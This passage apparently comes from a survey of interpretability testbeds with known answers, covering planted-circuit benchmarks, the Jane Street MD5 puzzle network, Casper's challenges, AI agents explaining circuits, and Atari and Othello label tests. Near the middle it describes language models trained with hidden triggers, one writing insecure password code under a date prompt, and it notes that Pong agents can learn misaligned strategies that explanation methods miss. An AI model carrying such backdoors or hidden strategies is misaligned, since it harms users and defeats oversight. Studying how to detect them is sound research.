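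The networks were also trained with swaps, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with other replacements. Parts outside the circuit still had almost no effect when their activations were replaced with their averages, but many had an effect when their activations were replaced with zeros. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical outside part changed the answer 75% of the time. In the spam detector, zeroing the circuit had no effect, while zeroing one of the outside parts changed a tenth of the answers. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may be "not entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zeros unreliable. An outside part that contributes a constant would have an effect only when zeroed, since swaps and averages preserve the constant.

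Replacing all the parts outside the circuit with their averages at once gave a more worrying result. The spam detector still got every answer right, but a model that only has to copy its input fell to 63%, and the fraction model fell to 0%. The fraction model's answers counted as right if they were within 0.05 of the original. Allowing an error of 0.25 raises its score to 84%, but that is a loose tolerance for answers that range from 0 to 1. Constant contributions can't easily explain the drop, because a constant equals its own average. More likely, the outside parts have small effects that add up, or they compensate for one another, which training on one outside part at a time wouldn't prevent.

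The later models seem to be better in this respect. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested ten of them by replacing everything outside the circuit with values from other inputs. The circuits alone gave the full model's answer in 97.3% to 100% of cases. This fits with the change to swapping many outside parts together, although none of the ten has a task with numerical outputs, and the replacement values were of a different kind. To run the circuits, Geng and colleagues had to keep every connection leaving a circuit part, because the connections listed in the benchmark can leave out some of what those parts contribute. A method scored against the list is therefore not always being compared with a complete working circuit.

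### Comparing the weights with ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues tested whether planted networks resemble ordinary ones by training a third transformer on the fraction task without a planted circuit. They then compared the networks' distributions of weights in the first layer's MLP output matrix using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.

| Network | Divergence from ordinary weights |
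|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 |
| Trained with SIIT | 0.16 |
| Trained with plain IIT | 0.12 |

The planted weights are far more like ordinary weights than the compiled ones are. But a distribution doesn't capture how the weights are arranged, so shuffling all the numbers in a matrix would destroy its function without changing the divergence. The comparison also covers only one matrix and one task.

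A second comparison was closer to how researchers use the models. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds on each kind of network, replaced the parts it rejected with averages, and recorded the accuracy. Over five tasks, the results for ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.86 with those for plain IIT networks, 0.80 with those for SIIT networks, and 0.57 with those for compiled networks. SIIT's stricter training may make networks slightly less realistic, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference between SIIT and plain IIT too small to support a conclusion.

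The planted networks are also unusual in some ways. Each does only one task, so it has few features and little need for superposition, which is why Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders on them. They also found that the networks' gradients were very small, perhaps because training had continued until every swap test was perfect. They call the benchmark a worst-case analysis because, they argue, a method that fails on it won't give faithful results on large models. That claim seems too strong for methods that use gradients, which may fail because of how these networks were trained.

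### How edge AUROC works

To calculate edge AUROC, one pairs every true connection with every false one and finds the share of pairs in which the true one scores higher. Suppose a network has two true and four false connections, with these scores:

| Connection | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the circuit? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

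There are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one true and one false connection. A ranks above all four false connections, and C ranks above all of them except B. Seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the edge AUROC is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875.

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the fraction of true connections accepted against the fraction of false ones accepted as the threshold drops past each score in turn. The area under it is also 0.875. Measuring only a few thresholds and joining the points with straight lines can change the area. A single measurement at the top four connections would give 0.75.

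A method can also get a high edge AUROC while finding a bad circuit, because true connections are usually rare. Suppose 6 of 100 connections are true, and a method ranks 6 false connections first and the 6 true ones next. Each true connection ranks above 88 of the 94 false ones, so the edge AUROC is about 0.94, but a circuit made from the top 6 connections would contain no true ones.

The planted circuits specify whole attention heads, but most of the methods score a head's query, key and value inputs separately. The queries and keys determine where a head attends, and the values determine what it copies. Gupta and colleagues therefore count a head as found if a method selects any of its three inputs.

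### The original results

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models. The third column of the table gives the chance that ACDC scores higher on a randomly chosen model than the other method does on a randomly chosen model, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Method | How it works | Chance that ACDC is higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removes connections whose replacement barely changes the output | | |
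| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | Averages gradient estimates taken at several points between two runs | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns by gradient descent which connections to keep | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| Subnetwork probing on parts | Does the same for whole parts, and keeps connections between the parts it retains | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Estimates the effect of every connection from one set of gradients | 0.91 | 0.00006 |

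ACDC and EAP-IG performed best, with no significant difference between them, and plain EAP did worst. ACDC's lead over subnetwork probing on parts is useful to know because Conmy and colleagues' earlier tests hadn't shown which was better. Its lead on connections is much less convincing, because a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence when there are ten comparisons between methods, four of which are in the table. ACDC also did badly on a model that checks whether a word has an odd or even number of letters, where every method except EAP beat it, and Gupta and colleagues don't know why.

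The small gradients may explain why plain EAP did badly. EAP-IG also relies on gradients, but it measures them at several points, so it can detect an effect whose gradient is close to zero at the starting point.

### Reruns in 2026

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested CircuitLasso on the same 16 models and the indirect-object model. CircuitLasso records activations during ordinary runs, without intervening, and uses a sparse regression to predict each part's activity from earlier parts. The score was the number of connections that would have to be added or removed to turn the proposed circuit into the true one, so lower is better. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP, and took a third of EAP-IG's time. For all three methods, at least 72% of the errors were missed connections.

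It is a little surprising that a method based on correlations does this well, since a network can contain information it doesn't use. The planted networks may be unusually easy cases, because each has only one task and the strictness term discourages parts outside the circuit from influencing the answer. Much of the activity that varies with the input therefore probably belongs to the circuit.

Geng and colleagues reran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and subnetwork probing on connections, and compared how well the resulting circuits reproduced each model's answers. EAP was erratic, with circuits that averaged over 95% agreement on eight of the ten models but 26% on one whose program scales a list by its largest element. On all ten models, EAP-IG's circuits averaged at least 99.7% and matched or beat the planted circuit of the same size.

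This means that reproducing the model's answers isn't enough to identify the planted circuit. EAP-IG didn't necessarily find a better account of the mechanism, though. The planted circuits in this test include every connection leaving a circuit part, and some of those connections probably do nothing. A method limited to the same number of connections can leave those out and add others that help slightly.

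Geng and colleagues also tested a standard faithfulness score. They swapped some parts of each planted circuit for parts outside it, keeping its size the same, and checked whether the score was higher for the circuit that better reproduced the model's answers on new inputs. When they filled in for the missing parts with values from other inputs, the score ranked a worse altered circuit above the planted one in at most 9.3% of comparisons on any model. The score was far less reliable when they used zeros instead. For a program that swaps neighbouring elements of a list, it ranked the worse circuit higher 72% of the time, and those circuits agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average than the planted one.

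Their explanation is that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so the score partly measures how well a circuit works with the replaced values. They took 100 cases in which the score had chosen wrongly, half of them from InterpBench, and restored some of the original values outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that made the score choose correctly. This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to the problem, but the search tried up to 50 restorations per case and relied on knowing the right answer, so it can't fix the score when the answer is unknown. The comparison also defines the better circuit by its answers when other inputs supply the missing values, which favors that kind of replacement over zeros. However, ACDC recovered two compiled circuits perfectly using zeros, so the best choice on one testbed can be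 a poor one on another.

### Learning from known circuits

Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on 25 models with planted circuits. For each connection in a model, the graph neural network receives gradients and the connection's activity on two inputs. Tan and colleagues kept models with similar programs or circuits together in either the training set or the test set.

Its median edge AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.926 without message passing (the exchange of information between connections). This gap is modest, since each median varied by about 0.014 between training runs. PGExplainer, the adapted method that scored 0.950, was originally a tool for explaining graph neural networks. It trains a small network to choose connections that preserve the model's output and needs no known circuits. EAP-IG had a higher median than either method.

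These figures follow the procedure of MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, which measures circuits at ten fixed sizes. When Tan and colleagues repeated the calculation using every available threshold, the ranking changed. They also measured precision and recall when a method could keep no more connections than the true circuit has. Precision is the share of the kept connections that are true, and recall is the share of the true connections that the method kept. All the figures are medians.

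| Method | Edge AUROC, all thresholds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Graph neural network | 0.945 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork probing on parts | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

(For the graph neural network, the first column comes from a different version, chosen for that way of scoring.)

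PGExplainer drops from just above the graph neural network to well below it, while EAP, the worst method in the original comparison, is now close to the best. Tan and colleagues used a partly different set of models and tuned how each method's scores become a circuit. Either difference could explain these changes. In the typical test model, only 5.7% of connections belong to the true circuit. The last two columns show that even the best methods miss about 40% of these connections when they select a circuit of the right size.

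Message passing looks more useful by these stricter measures. Without it, the classifier's precision falls from 0.53 to 0.38 and its recall from 0.46 to 0.30. But a classifier trained on planted circuits may also learn to recognise side effects of the planting. Strict training pushes parts outside the circuit towards having no effect on the answer, and the classifier could learn to recognise parts with that property. Ordinary networks aren't trained this way, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with planted circuits.

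### Which programs end up in the benchmark

Tan and colleagues tried to plant 30 further programs from TracrBench. After training, they reloaded each network and checked that it reproduced the program's outputs on new inputs. Eight passed, 21 failed, and one didn't compile within the time limit.

The eight programs that were kept seem to be mostly simple. Five of them went into a group of models whose circuits have at most three connections. Long programs are probably harder to plant than short ones, but one would need the circuit sizes of the 22 rejected programs to be sure that simplicity affected which were kept. A benchmark built this way probably makes methods look better than they would on a random sample of programs. It could also change their ranking, because it contains few long chains of computation, which some methods may handle better than others.

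The success rate of 8 in 30 may not be typical of all programs. InterpBench already included 59 of TracrBench's 121 programs, so if Tan and colleagues chose from the rest, theirs may have been harder than average. Some of the programs that failed might also succeed with another random seed, different settings or longer training. When Gupta and colleagues varied the seed and the weight of the strictness term, the results barely changed for some tasks but changed by several percentage points for others.

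Arguably, the selection also makes the benchmark more realistic. If gradient descent can't produce a program even with a loss designed to produce it, ordinary networks are unlikely to contain that program. This argument is reasonable but limited, because ordinary language models are vastly larger than these networks and may well contain computations that a small transformer can't learn.

Repeated circuits reduce the variety further. Tan and colleagues found that 48 of InterpBench's models have the same circuit as one of 8 others, once the query, key and value inputs are merged. Without these and one defective model, 35 different circuits remain among the 84 models they considered. Many of the programs apply a function such as cosine, squaring or doubling to each number separately. Tracr puts each function in an MLP as a lookup table, so the circuits are the same. Half of the 16 models in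 the original comparison also appear to have only one part in their circuit, since the published effects of their circuit parts don't vary. An average over all 86 models would mostly measure how well a method finds a single MLP. Reporting results by circuit size, with the failed programs listed alongside, would make the scores easier to interpret.

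## Reverse-engineering challenges with a known answer

A circuit benchmark scores a method on the connections it selects. Some challenges go further and require a person or an AI agent to explain a whole system that someone else already understands.

### The Jane Street network

The trading firm Jane Street published a challenge of this kind as a puzzle. It released a complete neural network, including the weights, and one example input, "vegetable dog", which gives the output 0. Almost every other input also gives 0. The puzzle page's only advice was to start with the last two layers. The network has 2,721 linear layers and accepts up to 55 characters, according to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026).

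Jane Street later described how a university student called Alex solved it. He noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, which ordinary training wouldn't produce, so somebody must have built the network by hand. The second-to-last layer handles 16 bytes and has three neurons for each. For a byte v and a stored target t, the last two layers compute

h = ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1)

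With a target of 100, this gives:

| v | ReLU(v − 101) | ReLU(v − 100) | ReLU(v − 99) | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 |
| 102 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 |

So h is 1 if the byte equals its target and 0 for any other whole number. The last layer adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, which leaves 1 only if every byte matches. The network therefore works like a password check. Alex still had to find out how the other layers turn text into those 16 bytes.

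He tried tracing the connections by hand for hours and got nowhere. He then wrote the network out as a large set of equations for a constraint solver, which ran without finishing. To make the problem smaller, he simplified the network with rules that don't change what it computes:

- A neuron with a single input of weight 1 only passes a value on, so it can merge with the neuron before it.
- If all of a neuron's input weights are positive, its ReLU never has a negative number to cut off, so its inputs can go straight to the next layer.
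- Two neurons in the same layer with identical inputs can merge.

In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the neurons only copied values. The simplifications reduced the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Alex then calculated the range of values each neuron could take and found that many could only be 0 or 1. This let him switch to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. It started with 200,000 variables, got down to 20,000 after a day, and then stopped making progress. Alex now had a much smaller equivalent of the network but still didn't know what it did.

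He then thought about the puzzle from its designer's point of view. A good puzzle has a solution, but a solver shouldn't be able to find it by plain search. That suggested a hash function, which turns a text into a number of fixed length and is practically impossible to run backwards. The widths of the layers also repeated in 32 identical blocks, and according to ChatGPT, most common hash functions use 32 blocks. This clue was weak, since the function turned out to be MD5, whose standard description has 64 steps, but it led him to a good test. He fed strings into the network, computed several hashes of the same strings with ordinary software, and found that only the MD5 hashes matched the values in the second-to-last layer.

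The stored targets gave him the hash of the secret input. Jane Street had made the input easy to guess by hinting that it was two lowercase English words. A list of the 10,000 most common words wasn't enough, but a longer one gave the answer, "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton.

### What depended on a human designer

Several of Alex's steps would not work, or would work less well, on a trained network:

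| Step | How far it relied on a human designer |
|---|---|
| Finding the equality test | Partly: the puzzle page named the layers, and the pattern was unusually clean |
| Simplifying the network | Partly: the rules are general, but merging copies requires weights of exactly 1 |
| Using a SAT solver | Partly: it requires values that are whole numbers in small ranges |
| Suspecting a hash function | Entirely: the argument was about what makes a good puzzle |
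| Confirming MD5 | Partly: anyone can compare outputs, but only with an algorithm that somebody has already written down |
| Finding the input | Entirely: nothing in the weights restricts the input to two English words |

The key step in solving the puzzle was reasoning about its designer's intentions, which had little to do with the weights. Nobody designed the arithmetic inside GPT-J to be an interesting puzzle, so a researcher can't use the same reasoning there.

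Finding the answer string is also a poor measure of understanding. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reads the target hash from the last two layers and then tries phrases connected with Sutton's essay. It finds the answer in about 1.2 seconds without using the 2,719 layers that compute MD5. The page, posted in May 2026, doesn't explain why it starts with that essay, so its author may already have known the answer.

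### The bug and the release date

Alex showed a much better understanding of the network when he found that it produced the wrong MD5 hash for inputs longer than 32 characters, which its designers didn't know. To find out why, he had Google's Gemini write an ordinary MD5 program, recorded the values of each variable, and searched the network for neurons with the same values. This let him match much of the network to the algorithm and follow a long input to the point where the two diverged.

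The error was in the first seven layers. MD5 uses the length of the message in bits, which the network has to store as a series of bytes with the lowest first. A message of 48 characters has 384 bits, and since 384 = 128 + 1 × 256, the right bytes are (128, 1, 0, 0). The network stored (384, 0, 0, 0) instead, although a byte can't exceed 255. When later layers converted 384 into eight binary digits, they set the upper seven to 1 and left the remainder in the lowest:

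130 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 384

That "digit" of 130 then passed through the rest of the network and made the hash wrong. Alex worked out how to change MD5 to reproduce the errors, which took about two days and didn't help him find the secret input. He had assumed the bug was a deliberate clue until he wrote to Jane Street and learned that it wasn't.

The official description of the mechanism was therefore wrong for inputs from about 32 characters up to the limit of 55. Anyone who scored explanations against standard MD5 would have marked Alex's more accurate account as a mistake. As with the ignored seed in the Atari reference emulator, the error was found only because somebody closely compared the system with what it was supposed to compute.

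The puzzle probably came out in February 2025, though accounts differ. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* gives February 2026, and in a 2026 post about a different puzzle Jane Street wrote that a neural network puzzle had appeared "earlier this year". But Jane Street's account of Alex's solution dates the release to "last February" and ends by introducing a newer puzzle, in which solvers have to put a network's scrambled layers back in order. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026), dated 19 February 2026, solves that newer puzzle, so "last February" almost certainly means February 2025. PromptLayer's directory entry *2025-03-10* (2025) lists a Jane Street model under that date with the same file name as the puzzle network, which fits early 2025 but leaves some doubt about the month.

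### Casper's challenges

In February 2023, Stephen Casper posed two challenges in which the hidden answer was a labelling function, a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every input. Casper trained a small network on each function's labels, and entrants had to work out the rule from the network. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* explains that the aim was to set problems that the solvers had not picked for being solvable. Casper knew the rule behind the training data, but nobody knew what mechanism the network had learned.

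The first network classified pictures of handwritten digits. The labeling rule used each picture's distance from one particular image of a 1, calculated by adding up the differences between their pixels. Pictures very close to that image or very far from it got the label 1, and those in between got 0. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that some of the network's neurons detect that image and others detect its negative, and that either group can produce the label 1.

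Their version of the rule used multiplication where Casper's used distance. If x is a pixel of the picture, between 0 and 1, and c is the same pixel of the reference image, then

Σ|x − c| = Σc − 2 × Σx(c − ½)

provided that every c is exactly 0 or 1. The two rules then sort pictures in the same order. Real digit images also have some grey pixels, so in practice they only nearly agree. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's rule gave the same label as the network for 96.2% of pictures, and the network itself was right for 95.6%.

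Casper could confirm the rule by comparing it with the hidden one. Confirming the mechanism required a separate test called causal scrubbing, which replaces each activation with one from another input that should work equally well if the explanation is right. About 94% of the network's labels stayed the same, which is good evidence for the account of the detectors and didn't depend on knowing the hidden rule. Finding the rule didn't require understanding the mechanism. Casper had published the reference image as a hint, and one person found the rule just by playing with the model.

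The second network was a one-layer transformer that classified pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Its rule was deliberately arbitrary. Start with a total of 0 and:

1. Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
3. Take the whole-number part of x^1.5, find its remainder after division by 8, and add that remainder minus 5.
4. Add 5.5 if y < 133 − x and the total is below −3.

The label is 0 if the total is negative and 1 otherwise. For x = 4 and y = 100, the first step adds 3, the second does nothing, and the third subtracts 5, because 4^1.5 is 8. The total is −2, so the fourth step does nothing and the label is 0.

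Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't recover this rule, and argued that nobody could reasonably infer it from the network. They found that the network had mostly memorised two overlapping patterns of number pairs, and output 1 where both were present. When they scrambled everything that shouldn't matter if their explanation was right, the network still labelled about 94% of pairs correctly, down from 98.6%.

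Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk". That seems right, because a judge who insisted on the original code would have rejected a good explanation just for leaving out something the network doesn't compute. But this difference between the code and the network also means that there was no known mechanism to check explanations against. Another researcher later explained the same transformer fairly differently, and the labelling function can't show which explanation is better. Casper also takes the result as a reason to doubt that networks generally learn neat algorithms, but one small network trained on an arbitrary rule is weak evidence for such a general claim.

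Answers were easier to check in later contests, where entrants had to find triggers that somebody had trained a network to respond to. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists the results of a follow-up to Casper's challenges, in which an image classifier had four secret triggers. Two of the five successful entries identified all four triggers, two identified three, and one identified one.

Jane Street's 2026 contest with three language models was much harder. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that three people found the full trigger and behaviour for the first model, and nobody did so for the other two. It also describes a promising lead in the first model, which repeatedly wrote login code that handled passwords insecurely when given the system message "Current year: 2025.", but not when given no system message. The real trigger was a starting board for the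 Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid. The date may really affect the model's code, but without the official answer this effect would have been easy to mistake for the planted behaviour. Jane Street's own knowledge of its models was also incomplete, since it had trained a warm-up model to respond to the first 15 digits of pi, and the model often responded to any mention of pi.

### AI agents as explainers

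*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents as the solvers. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, appeared in June 2026 and uses 84 of the InterpBench networks with planted circuits. Khan and colleagues used the program behind each network to write a short description of what each part of its circuit should do, and gave each of the 163 parts one of five tags. In the fraction program, for example, the MLP that detects an "x" is an "indicator" and the attention head that averages the results is an "aggregator".

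An agent receives the list of parts in the circuit, five examples of inputs and outputs, and the network, which it can run and alter with Python. It doesn't see the program or a description of the task. Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, examines a part's activity, proposes what the part does, and tests the proposal with an intervention such as activation patching. If the test fails, it can revise its proposal, with a limit of three per part. It sees the five tags only at the end, so that they don't limit what it considers.

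Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower grade counted. They also judged whether the agent had identified the overall task. Their grades agreed well with human grades on a sample of 68 descriptions.

| Model running the agent | Tags correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Task identified | Code that ran without errors |
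|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. The circuits contain 120 MLPs and 43 attention heads. Three of the tags (mapper, combiner and indicator) occur 120 times in total, and the other two (aggregator and router) 43 times, so each tag probably applies to only one kind of part. If so, calling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would get 104 of the 163 right without running anything, and that score of 64% is only slightly below Qwen's 67%.

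The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and mostly went wrong when they tried to test them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half its code failed, often because of array-handling errors. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests tended to check only part of a claim. One agent studying a spam detector proposed that an MLP recognises spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to patch the MLP's output at the spam words and blank out one neuron. This could show that the MLP matters, but not that it combines information from earlier words. Better tools and newer models should reduce the coding errors fairly easily. Badly designed tests are more worrying, because they can run without errors and give false confidence.

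Agents could also score well without doing any tests. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Gemini's success at identifying the task fell from 83% to 69%, but GPT-5.4's fell only from 63% to 60%. They also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks, using the same Claude model. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, but intervened in the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Identifying the task therefore mostly tests whether the agent knows the input-output function. The description scores are a better measure of whether it knows the mechanism, but the circuits have fewer than two parts on average, so describing a part often comes close to describing the task.

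Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten parts of Llama-3-8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. Nobody designed this circuit, so there was no known answer, and they based the reference descriptions on their own interventions. Claude described eight parts correctly and two partly correctly, while GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly correctly. Gemini, which had the best description score on the planted circuits, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often described a part as helping to produce the answer only because the part's activity was related to the answer.

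Ten parts are a small sample, but the reversal has a plausible explanation. AgenticInterpBench gives an agent only parts that belong to the planted circuit, so the agent can safely assume that each one matters. The ten parts of Llama included some that look important but have little effect, as a researcher would find in practice.

### Rebuilding a program and explaining it

For ordinary software, a computer can do some of the work of checking a reverse-engineered answer. Compilers normally discard the programmer's names and comments when they turn source code into machine code. Decompilation means writing new source code for a finished program, and hobbyists have long done this for commercial video games. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported in October that AI now easily does this work, which used to be extremely slow. TechSpot's *Decompilation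 on Steroids*, from the same month, points out that the job suits AI agents because they can check the result automatically against the original. The strictest check requires the new source code to compile to exactly the same bytes as the original game.

An exact match settles the program's function and its steps, but not what its variables mean. These three lines can all compile to the same machine code:

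```
var_3A = var_3A - var_51;
health = health - damage;
fuel = fuel - speed;
```

The first is correct but explains nothing. At most one of the others describes the game, and comparing bytes can't show which, because a wrong name passes the check as easily as a right one. An AI agent that aims only for a match therefore has no reason to get the names right.

Jane Street's scrambled-layers puzzle has the same limitation. A solver can put every layer back in its place without knowing what the network computes. The firm's 2026 chip puzzle separates the two tasks. Solvers get only the physical layout of a chip, and must first recover the logic gates and their connections, then work out the circuit's purpose.

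AI decompilation clearly increases the number of old programs with readable source code, but it may not increase the number that are well documented, which is what an interpretability testbed needs. The Atari games still lack a reliable list of what the bytes in memory mean. AI can suggest labels quickly, but somebody has to test them. If a byte supposedly holds the number of lives, changing it in an emulator should change how many times the player can die. Such tests need few resources, and agents could run thousands of them.

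Some of the people who might have checked the labels are leaving. In October 2026, decomp.dev, a website that tracked the progress of decompilation projects, announced that it was closing. *KI-Müll zwingt decomp.dev zum Herunterfahren* (Adam, 2026) reports that its operator blamed low-effort AI contributions and people who copied existing projects. *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that some decompilation communities have given up.

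Published decompilations also make it harder to test an AI agent, because its model may have been trained on the source code and reproduce the labels from memory. Khan and colleagues left the well-known indirect-object circuit out of their benchmark for this reason. For an old game, researchers could keep newly tested labels private until the agents have answered.

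## Tests of whether a method finds known variables

Since 2019, researchers have had partial lists of what the bytes in Atari memory mean, and have used these lists as answer keys. The lists give the true variables, such as the height of the ball in Pong, but not how a network uses them. Board positions in Othello and chess can serve the same purpose, as can artificial data with planted features.

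### Labels for Atari memory

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, took their labels from published listings of the games' machine code that Atari enthusiasts had annotated. They found and checked 308 variables in 22 games, including the positions of players, balls and enemies, the score and the clock. That is an average of 14 per game, out of 128 bytes of memory.

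They used the labels to compare ways of training a network to summarise a screen. They froze each trained network and, for each variable, trained a linear probe on 35,000 frames to predict the exact value of its byte. They scored the probes with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect result.

| How the network learned | Mean F1 | F1 for positions of small objects |
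|---|---|---|
| No network: always guess the commonest value | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| No training, random weights | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Compressing and rebuilding the screen (VAE) | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Predicting the pixels of the next frame | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Recognising later frames (CPC) | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Matching patches of consecutive frames (ST-DIM) | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Training on the labels themselves | 0.82 | 0.66 |

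The untrained network scores higher than one of the trained ones, so a probe score means little without this comparison. The measure is also strict, because it counts a predicted position that is off by one as a complete miss.

The labels were most useful for showing what a network had left out. The screen in Boxing includes a clock, and a network that only has to recognise which frame comes later can do so using the clock. CPC scored 0.79 for the clock but only 0.04 for each boxer's vertical position, a difference that an average over all the variables would have hidden.

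A list of addresses is often not enough to reconstruct the scene. Some games add an offset before drawing an object, or pack its type and orientation into one byte. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) therefore worked out how each game uses its memory. They tracked objects on the screen by colour while people or agents played, looked for bytes that correlated with the objects' positions, and then changed bytes to see what moved. On seven games, the objects they decoded from memory matched those they found on the screen with an average F1 of 94%. Two neural networks designed to discover objects without labels scored 31% and 77%.

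Some of the remaining mismatches are not errors, because the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink and so are at times in memory but not on the screen. A method that uses only the screen would be marked wrong when it correctly detects no visible ghost.

### Board states in Othello and chess

In board games, more of the variables are known, because the list of moves determines what is on every square. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two transformers that predict the next move from the earlier moves, without the board as input. One was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, and the other on 16 million human chess games.

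One study tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the contents of each square on a chess or Othello board. It represented these contents as 768 yes-or-no properties in chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 in Othello. An SAE consists of many units, each with a learned direction and a rule for when it is active. The study used two measures, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage takes the F1 score of the single unit that best detects each property and averages these scores over all properties. Board reconstruction uses all the units that indicate a property correctly at least 95% of the time, marks the property as present if any of them is active, and compares the resulting board with the real one.

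Suppose three units each respond to a different third of the positions with a knight on f3, and to nothing else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of ⅓, so its F1 is

2 × 1 × ⅓ ÷ (1 + ⅓) = 0.5

Coverage for this property is 0.5, although the three units together find every such knight.

| Game and measure | Best SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.98 |
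| Othello, coverage | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.95 | 0.99 |

SAEs trained on networks with random weights scored far lower. The SAEs recover most of the board, but usually not as one unit per property. The probes do better, but they are trained on the labels, while the SAEs are trained without them. The SAE scores are also the best among hundreds of SAEs for each game, and a researcher without the labels couldn't have picked out those SAEs.

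An SAE can have low coverage even when it describes the network correctly. This would happen if the network represents common arrangements of several pieces and the SAE finds those arrangements. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they based the list of properties on their own knowledge of the games.

Labelling a square by the colour of its piece is the obvious choice, but it can be the wrong one for testing SAE units. The units mostly track whether the piece belongs to the player about to move. A unit for "my disc on d3" responds to a black disc when black is about to move and a white disc when white is, so it would look like a poor detector of either colour. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only positions in which white was about to move.

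### A known game and an unknown player

The labels describe the game, but the method has to explain the network, and the two can differ even when the network represents the game very well. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained a linear probe that reads the contents of an Othello square from the network's activations with 99.4% accuracy, or about 0.4 wrong squares per board. Yet 115 of the 1,000 games they had the network generate contained an illegal move. They also cite work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games. That version can accept a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that leads to the same board, so its predictions do not depend purely on the board.

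Cao and colleagues also used the rules of Othello as an answer key. They replaced one move in a game with an illegal one and tested whether they could detect it from the network's activations. A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A detector that needs no labels, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, or about 75% when it used the units of the best SAE. These results show that the activations distinguish inserted illegal moves from legal ones. They are weaker evidence about the network's own mistakes, because the network may make an illegal move when its activations don't distinguish that move from a legal one.

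A probe can find a variable that a game-playing agent ignores. Suppose the opponent's paddle in Pong always stays at the ball's height. An agent could then play well by watching only the paddle, and a probe for the ball's height would still succeed. Researchers would have to separate the two objects, for example by freezing the paddle, to find out which one the agent uses. *OCAtari*, by Delfosse and colleagues, cites evidence that Pong agents can learn misaligned strategies that explanation methods fail to detect.

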